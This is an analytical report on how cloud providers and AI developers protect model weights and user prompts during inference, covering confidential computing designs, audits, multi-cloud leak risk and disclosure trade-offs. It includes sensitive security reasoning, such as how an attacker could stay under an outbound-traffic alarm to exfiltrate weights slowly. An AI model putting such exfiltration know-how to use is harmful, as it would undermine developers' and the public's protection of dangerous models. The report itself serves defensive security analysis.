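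Until June 2026, AWS's Bedrock had never shared prompts with model makers. That policy changed when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June. Customers could use them only in a mode that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt.

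AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary, but Anthropic said on its help page that the data would stay in AWS. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* suggests that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where AWS stored it. The article also complains that a single call could turn on sharing for a whole account. AWS logged the call under a different event source from the rest of Bedrock, so customers' existing alarms could miss it.

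AWS has since taken over the review. According to its current documentation, Bedrock shares no content with model makers, even if a customer leaves the old sharing mode on. A customer who wants protection against another change can set an organisation-wide rule that blocks every mode except zero retention. Models that require review then become unavailable, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.

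### The review of Nitro

NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reviewed Nitro for AWS in late 2022 and early 2023. Its report, published in French as *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), examines seven claims. Four are that AWS employees can't log in to hosts, access customer content through administrative commands, read it from encrypted storage or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that administrative commands always require authorisation, that AWS always logs them, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

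Redford and Kuan found nothing in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims. They also describe sensible precautions beyond those claims, such as oper
access tokens that expire quickly and quotas on how many machines one operator can affect in a given period.

The evidence was mostly interviews with Nitro's engineers and documents from AWS. The reviewers did no hands-on testing and didn't examine in depth how AWS had built individual components. NCC Group states that it can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that the real system matches its design. The reviewers excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security, which an attacker would probably study first. They also give no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to.

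The storage claim covers weights only if they are on encrypted volumes, and AWS customers can still create unencrypted ones. Part of the reasoning is also that AWS and its employees have no business reason to want customers' data. That is persuasive for an ordinary company's files, but much less so for model weights, which a foreign intelligence service might pay an employee to copy.

Wilson's summary that the review affirmed all of Nitro's security claims is fair only if it refers to these seven claims and to Nitro's design. The review also predates Mantle by more than two years, so it can't support the promises about Bedrock's inference engine.

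In 2026, AWS added much stronger evidence for one of the parts that NCC Group had left out. Its new Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines from each other, comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematical proof. According to Wilson, AWS proved that the code is memory-safe and that no unauthorised information passes between virtual machines, among other properties. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as specified, so it doesn't rule out physical attacks, and it doesn't limit what software AWS can sign and install later.

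### NVIDIA's design for machines the customer controls

A developer that ships its model to a customer wants to keep the weights from the people who run the machines. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference architecture, a hosted API protects the developer's model but sends the customer's data elsewhere, while open weights let the customer keep its data but expose the model. NVIDIA aims to protect both with confidential computing, and describes an implementation that uses components from the software companies Canonical and Fortanix.

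The developer supplies the model server as an encrypted virtual machine image, along with separately encrypted weights. The platform operator, who may work for the customer or a contractor, starts the image on suitable hardware. A key-release service then provides the key after attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the host can run the service but can't read the model, the prompts or the answers. It can still observe encrypted files, the size and timing of network traffic, and whether the virtual machine is running.

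NVIDIA requires any component that can read weights, prompts, the KV cache or even request metadata to be inside the attested boundary. Taken literally, this includes the customer's gateway, which needs request metadata to identify callers. That seems stricter than necessary for protecting the weights, since the gateway doesn't need access to them and belongs to the customer, who wrote the prompts.

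NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party something to do and something it must not get:

| Party | What the others rely on it for | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved program | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer | Deciding which data may enter and what the logs keep | Readable weights and keys |
| Platform operator | Launching the image correctly and keeping it running | Readable weights, keys and decrypted memory |
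| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct attestation tools and patches | Production keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing the agreed policy | Administration of the host, by default |

The key-release service is the most sensitive of these. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a compromised key-release administrator, so whoever runs the service is inside the weight boundary. If the customer's own staff run it, the encryption doesn't keep the weights from the customer.

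NVIDIA's threat model also excludes a malicious image supplied by the model provider, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, applications that log prompts, side channels, physical attacks and denial of service. Some of these exclusions mainly hurt the customer and others the developer.

By default, the customer can't inspect the encrypted program it runs. NVIDIA argues that the parties can agree on signed files, permitted network paths and logging rules without reading each other's source code, but accepts that some customers will want a source review or a reproducible build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic are more cautious, arguing that if one party builds the program alone, the others can't know whether that party has added a function that reveals their secrets. A customer without the source code still controls the network and can block every connection except those to its gateway and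 the key service. The connection to the key service needs a tight limit on data volume, because a program designed to leak prompts could send them over it.

For the developer, physical attacks are the most serious exclusion. A customer who owns the servers already has the physical access and control of the host that the TEE.fail attack needs. Giving the key only to listed machines doesn't help if the thief owns one of them. NVIDIA promises protection from people with privileged access "through normal platform control", which doesn't cover putting a circuit board under a memory module.

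Vulnerable code is almost as bad, because the customer can send the model server any input without the developer watching and can delay installing a fix. The developer can remove the old image from the key policy, but a server that already has the key keeps running until somebody restarts it.

Customers gain privacy because the developer doesn't see their inputs or outputs, but this also prevents the developer from searching them for signs of misuse, a form of monitoring that Anthropic insists on for its most capable models. The arrangement therefore seems better suited to models whose theft or misuse would mainly cost money than to models with dangerous capabilities.

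Failures are harder to diagnose too. If the server starts giving nonsensical answers, the customer has the prompts and logs but can't look inside the virtual machine, while the developer has the code and weights but not the prompts or logs. They would probably have to agree on a harmless prompt that triggers the fault so the developer could reproduce it on its own machines.

### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

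Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, uses much of the same hardware in Model Vault Encrypted, but mainly to keep customers' prompts hidden from Cohere and the cloud operator. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the service as running inference in a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

The customer's program first checks the vault's attestation and refuses to connect if the environment isn't genuine or runs unexpected code. It then encrypts each request with a key that the TEE generated, so the load balancer and network handle only ciphertext. Inside the TEE, the system starts from a read-only image, and a container policy restricts what else may run.

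| | NVIDIA's reference architecture | Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Main secret in the published design | The developer's weights, and also the customer's data | The customer's prompts and answers |
| Who checks attestation | A key-release service, before it releases the weights' key | The customer's program, before it sends data |
| Where request encryption ends | At an approved gateway or at the virtual machine, depending on the deployment | Inside the TEE |
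| Attestation service | The parties choose one | Intel Trust Authority |
| Risks left over | Physical attacks, side channels, malicious or vulnerable code in the image | Physical attacks and side channels, among others |

Cohere calls the attestation service independent, and it is independent of Cohere. But when the vault runs on Intel processors, the customer relies on Intel both to build the TEE and to judge whether it is genuine. A customer who doesn't want to rely on Intel for both could ask for AMD machines.

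The primer covers keeping weights from the cloud operator in much less detail. It mentions that the weights pass through GPU memory, but doesn't explain how Cohere stores them or who can release their key. Another developer adopting the design to protect its own weights would have to add the encrypted storage and key policy itself.

### One model on several clouds and chips

Frontier models increasingly run in more than one of these arrangements. Anthropic's documentation covers its most capable models on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on its own platform. Bedrock also offers the latest GPT models alongside Claude, according to AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*, so two competing developers now rely on the same cloud to protect their weights.

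Each additional cloud gives a thief another place to try. If n hosting arrangements have independent chances p₁ to pₙ of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose two clouds each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights and a third has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one leaks them is 6.9%. Making the two better clouds ten times as safe reduces it only to 5.2%, but bringing the third up to their original standard reduces it to 3.0%. The weakest arrangement therefore sets a minimum for the risk, and the others add to it. A leak at any cloud exposes essentially the same weights, whereas a leak of conversations at one cloud doesn't affect customers who use only another.

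Clouds also use different chips. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Anthropic trains and serves its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs, and compares what vendors have documented about each type:

| Chip | Documented protection |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell GPUs | A confidential mode on the chip, with attestation |
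| AMD Instinct GPUs | A TEE on the CPU extends an encrypted link to the GPU, which has no TEE of its own |
| Google TPUs | Secure boot and a root of trust; no confidential mode as of October 2025 |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Nitro's isolation and attestation of the virtual machine; no documented confidential mode on the chip |

TPUs and Trainium lack memory encryption, as the blog post emphasises, but NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs don't encrypt HBM either. The NVIDIA GPUs differ in the rest of their confidential mode, without which a developer has to rely more on the cloud's hypervisor and staff. The comparison may soon be out of date, since a Google representative told elsiejang1 that more demand might put the feature on the TPU roadmap.

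A developer can keep its most sensitive model on the better-protected chips and offer smaller ones everywhere. elsiejang1 expects this to become harder as fleets grow more varied, and capacity shortages will make exceptions more tempting. Each chip type also needs its own version of the serving software, and each version can have its own flaws.

The formula assumes that the clouds fail independently. If one pipeline converts the weights and delivers them to every cloud, an intruder in that pipeline gets the weights no matter how well each cloud protects its copy. The developer should audit the pipeline before spending much on comparing clouds.

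### When the customer distrusts the model's owner

Customers may worry that a model's owner keeps some control over it after delivery. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Running the model on someone else's machines removes only some of that influence.

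InfoQ reports that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 appeared, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. AWS ran the servers, but Bedrock customers who had already built products on either model lost access because of a decision they had no part in. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock.

In NVIDIA's design, the customer gets more certainty about the version it runs. The model provider has no access to the machines, so it can't replace the weights of a running server. But it writes the key-release policy and can use it to block the server's next restart. A customer who can't accept that could insist on an independent key-release authority and a policy that neither side can change alone. The model provider would then find it harder to withdraw an old image with a security flaw, so the contract needs an emergency procedure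 for doing so.

Attestation can confirm which weights a server has loaded, but it doesn't show what the developer trained the model to do. A customer who can't read the weights has to judge the model by testing its answers, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

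## What AI developers have published about their inference security

The only way to learn where an AI developer draws its trust boundaries is usually to read the developer's own documents. Several companies have published such documents since 2024, but they are hard to compare because some describe a running service and others describe a plan. A company may also explain in detail how it protects prompts without mentioning the weights.

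### Designs that protect the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover the protection of weights most thoroughly. Their 2025 design assumes that the attacker controls the network, the storage and every machine outside the TEE, and still aims to keep the weights from the service provider. Its two versions differ in who can read the prompts. In one, the provider decrypts each prompt and passes it to the TEE, so the provider can read every conversation but not the weights. In the other, as in Cohere's service, only the TEE can decrypt the prompt. Both versions can run on the same hardware, so a customer who knows only that a service uses a TEE can't tell who can read the prompts.

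The paper gives design principles and doesn't describe how Anthropic serves Claude. It came up as evidence in an online argument about Anthropic's security, where one participant understood Claude's weights to run inside a locked-down TEE, but it can't show whether they do. Anthropic's risk reports and security roadmap are better evidence of current practice, and they list limits on outbound data among the controls in use.

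OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes six measures:

- trusted computing for accelerators
- isolation of networks and tenants
- better operational and physical security in data centres
- audits designed for AI
- AI for cyber defence
- redundancy and continued research

The first two are the most relevant to the weight boundary. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU, and their owner could encrypt them so that only a particular group of GPUs could decrypt them. Cloud engineers and data centre technicians would have no access without authorisation, and neither would an attacker using their credentials. OpenAI presented this as a goal that needed research and investment. NVIDIA's confidential mode now does part of it, although software in the CPU's TEE still handles the plaintext weights before the GPU receives them.

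OpenAI also explained that it can't protect a model by keeping it offline, the way people can with a cryptocurrency wallet, because a model has to be online to answer anyone.

In 2025, OpenAI set out security terms for the data centres it plans with other countries. It promised hardware-backed security and strong cryptography, and said that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval. It also promised to assess the risk of each new model before deployment, because some models may be unsuitable for some sites. The terms don't specify the hardware or explain what a local technician could do. A technician who can open a server may not count as having access to the model, but the TEE.fail attack depends largely on physical access.

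OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says the company currently encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, has several people approve access, and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections. It doesn't mention attestation or encryption while the model runs.

OpenAI may well use both. Its undated job advertisement, *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, describes a team that works on "GPU confidential computation" and names Nitro Enclaves, Intel SGX and AMD-SEV, but a job advertisement is weak evidence of what OpenAI already uses to serve customers.

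### Designs that protect the prompts

Google, Apple and Meta have each built a service that sends personal data from a phone to a large model and is meant to prevent the company from reading it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how such a request travels:

1. A separate server checks the phone and gives it an anonymous token. The token shows that the phone may use the service but doesn't identify its owner.
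2. The request goes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address from Google.
3. The phone checks the attestation of a front-end server in an AMD TEE and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The front end passes the request to other attested servers, including those with the TPUs that run the Gemini model.
5. The system discards the data when the user's session ends.

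Google designed the system so that its staff can't access user data, even in an emergency. This hides the prompts from Google but not the weights, because Google trained the models and has copies elsewhere. The ban on logins makes it harder for a rogue employee to copy weights from these servers, though the employee could look for a less well guarded copy. Google doesn't explain how it stores the weights, who can decrypt them, or how they reach the TPUs.

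Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes extending the service to Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple owns the models and Google owns the machines, so hiding the weights from the host would make more sense than in Google's own service. But Apple built its models with technology from Gemini, so it may worry less than other customers about what Google could learn from them.

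The measures that keep Google's administrators from reading users' data in memory should also keep them from reading the weights there. But Apple doesn't explain how it stores the weights or who can release the key that decrypts them. If Google could read the stored copy, the TEE wouldn't keep the weights secret from Google.

Some of Apple's measures would suit a weight boundary well. A dedicated process does the initial parsing of network data, and a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input holds the keys. Apple also restarts the shared inference software frequently, which limits how long an intruder can stay in it.

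Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users send messages to Meta's AI inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Meta promises that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read the messages. A second model, also in a TEE, checks the AI's message summaries against Meta's standards, so Meta can filter a conversation without seeing it.

For business customers who want none of their data retained, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related requests. Customers store the content themselves or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted under keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem but not the text that caused it. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

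This promise covers OpenAI's staff and stored data. Some program still has to read the conversations in plaintext, and OpenAI doesn't explain where that program runs or how a customer could check it. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) described the difficulty a year earlier. Encrypted messaging hides a text from the company that delivers it, but a chatbot's provider is one end of the conversation. OpenAI may be moving towards attestation, since Tetali's OpenAI talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, discusses it as a basis for safety checks.

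Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Anthropic soon planned an alternative that would let eligible companies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. The two developers were competing over who holds the conversations, which does not affect who can read the weights.

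The table compares the published designs. "Not stated" means the developer's document doesn't answer the question. "Not examined" means the comparison doesn't cover that point, though the company may have published something about it.

| Design | Weights hidden from | Prompts hidden from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025 | Service provider and users; optionally the owner's own staff | Service provider and model owner, in one version | Proposed |
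| OpenAI, six measures, 2024 | Unauthorised cloud staff; other tenants | Everyone between the user and the GPU | Proposed |
| OpenAI, sites abroad, 2025 | Anyone OpenAI hasn't approved | Not stated | Terms for partnerships |
| OpenAI, framework, 2026 | Anyone without approval from several people | Unauthorised people, with no details | In use |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Not stated | OpenAI's staff | In testing in August 2026 |
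| Google, Private AI Compute | Not stated | Google | In use |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Not stated | Apple and Google | In preview in summer 2026 |
| Meta, Private Processing | Not examined | Meta and WhatsApp | In use |
| Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

Going by Cohere's *Security Model*, its service belongs with those of Google, Apple and Meta, whereas NVIDIA's reference architecture covers both secrets.

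### Who can check the running code

Attestation gives outsiders little assurance if only the operator evaluates it. In Google's service, an internal system checks each server against internal reference values and gives a secret key to the servers it approves. Phones connect only to servers that can prove they have this key, so they depend on Google's judgement for most of the chain of trust.

Google also publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles traffic. An auditor who has examined a program can use its hash to confirm that Google hasn't replaced it, but the hash alone doesn't show what the program does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

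Apple goes considerably further by promising to publish all the binaries (the finished programs) and to give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack, so outsiders can also inspect the layer beneath the virtual machines.

For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. It also records all the hardware in a tamper-evident ledger. An attacker who forged an Intel attestation report, as in TEE.fail, would still have to get past the other vendor's attestation and get a machine into the ledger. A developer that already gives its key service a list of permitted machines could also require attestation from a second vendor.

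Users still have to trust Apple, because their devices accept any software Apple approves. Apple could approve a program that copies prompts, but it would have to publish that program where researchers might find the change. Some protections were not yet in place when the service began, and Apple planned to phase them in during the summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

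| Design | Is the code attested? | What outsiders can inspect | Chips | Is the control plane included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, to the key service and optionally to users | The TEE program's source code, as a goal | Any with suitable protection; NVIDIA's H100 is the example | Assumed hostile; limits on operators suggested |
| OpenAI, six measures, 2024 | GPUs, as a goal | Audits against AI-specific standards, as a goal | Accelerators in general | Isolated management networks, as a goal |
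| OpenAI, sites abroad, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI approves everyone with access |
| OpenAI, framework, 2026 | Not stated | Nothing directly; outside auditors check controls | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Not stated | Customers see full alerts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, Private AI Compute | Yes, mostly by Google's own service | Hashes; auditors saw more | AMD CPUs; TPUs from the sixth generation | Partly: only signed code and validated configurations run |
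| Apple, Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Yes, with two roots of trust for sensitive parts | Binaries, research tools and live test machines, as promised | Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs, Google's Titan chip | Host software is; the scheduler is not stated |
| Meta, Private Processing | Yes | Two detailed audit reports | Not examined | Not examined |

The developers are vaguest about the control plane. Apple counts everything from the firmware to the application as code that has to be trustworthy, but doesn't explain who can decide which machine runs what. An account that can start a modified server may matter more to the security of the weights than the choice of chip.

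Google describes its TPU platform as hardened, with properties comparable to those of a typical TEE, but elsiejang1 found no confidential mode on TPUs as of October 2025. Both claims can be true, because a platform can block logins and unapproved programs without a TEE on the chip itself. OpenAI lists NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and several cloud companies as suppliers, but doesn't state in its framework whether the weights get the same protection on all of these suppliers' hardware.

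### What independent reviewers have checked

*OpenPcc*, the paper behind the open-source prototype, grades designs by Google, Apple and Anthropic on seven properties, using only public material. The properties are:

- end-to-end encryption
- deletion of user data after each request
- reproducible builds
- anonymity
- remote attestation
- separation between the operator and whoever vouches for the hardware
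- hardware that anyone can buy

None of them concerns the weights, so a design could earn full marks while storing the model unencrypted.

The comparison table's grades are also questionable. Google gets full marks for separating operator and hardware vendor, but the text criticises Google for being both. Anthropic's design gets no marks for attestation, although the text says the design provides it. Apple's poor grades for separation and for proprietary hardware apply to the original service on Apple's chips, and the expansion to Google Cloud at least partly addresses both complaints. The prototype's designers chose the seven properties, and their system is the only one with full marks on all of them.

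According to the text, Apple publishes its server images but only part of the source code and build process, so researchers can confirm what is running but cannot rebuild it. Google and Anthropic had published neither source code nor binaries when the text was written.

Ten NCC Group consultants with inside access spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's service (NCC Group, 2025). They reviewed the overall architecture first, so Google's statement that an auditor validated the system's design is fair. They then reviewed selected components, including the model servers and the hardened TPU platform. The audit didn't cover the phone apps or the AMD-based confidential computing platform, which is the TEE the front end relies on.

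According to The Hacker News (2025), the consultants found that timing differences at the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the system at once, and their traffic would obscure the pattern.

Trail of Bits, which audited Meta's system, found that a malicious server could also identify users by giving each one a different encryption key and checking which key they used. Apple prevents this by publishing its keys in a public log. The auditors also found a flaw that Meta later fixed. Meta's attestation reports carried no proof that they were recent, so an attacker who had once extracted a key from a machine could have reused that machine's old report indefinitely.

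Trail of Bits rated Meta's lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because changing a single instruction could create a back door that a reviewer of the source code would never see. By late 2025, Meta had made some progress, but its builds were still not fully reproducible. This problem would affect weights just as much as messages.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which covers the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. The period examined ended on 30 April 2026, about five weeks before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, so the report can't support claims about the new machines.

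OpenAI relies on broader audits. Its framework cites SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and certification under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. OpenAI includes the weights among the assets its audited security programme protects, so these audits may examine the weight boundary more directly than the Google and Meta reviews do. But a certificate doesn't show which components hold the weights or who can start a program alongside them.

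### How much a developer should reveal

Companies publish more about how they protect prompts than about how they protect weights, and they have a commercial reason to. Google, Apple and Meta have to persuade users who don't trust them, and publishing a detailed design helps. A developer guarding its own weights has no commercial need to persuade outsiders. But if someone steals a model with dangerous capabilities, much of the harm falls on people who were never the developer's customers.

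Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret. Suppose an alarm goes off when outbound traffic reaches 50 kB per second. An attacker who knows this can send 49 kB per second and steal a compressed 58 GB model in about two weeks, while one who has to guess and cautiously stays at 5 kB per second needs more than four months. Attackers can also benefit from knowing software versions, exceptions and the weak points in a component graph.

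That argument is much weaker for the design itself. Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and a boundary that fails once someone describes it is weak. Insiders, and intruders who have spent a few weeks on the network, will know the layout anyway. OpenAI chose sensibly what to publish in 2024. Hoping to help other labs, it described how it restricted access to its research clusters, but Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* notes that the company did not disclose its detection controls.

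Commercial secrecy justifies withholding fewer details. InfoQ reports that Apple and Google haven't disclosed the price, capacity or regions of their arrangement, but an outsider needs none of these to judge the trust boundary. DeepSeek has published how many GPUs share each copy of its models, though it risked less than most developers would because it also releases those models' weights.

When developers publish little about their security, customers and regulators have less to judge it by. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the framework covers weight protection in only a few short table entries. Regulators may receive more detail privately. Readers cannot tell from the public version, or from OpenAI's 2024 account, whether an employee could start a program with the weight storage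 attached.

Exceptions are the most difficult details to publish, because inspectors and thieves both need them more than anything else. Anthropic redacted some of its caveats in August 2026, presumably to keep them from thieves.

Showing such details to a few trusted reviewers is a reasonable compromise. RAND outlines four ways to organise this. Government could enforce standards for developers of high-risk models, or run a programme that authorises developers for federal use. An industry consortium could certify its members, or companies could regulate themselves with more help from government.

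An industry consortium could probably set up certification the fastest, but its members would be paying for their own inspection. A government inspector could demand the full component graph and the list of people who can change the key policy, but the inspector's copy of the graph would need protection almost as good as the developer's.
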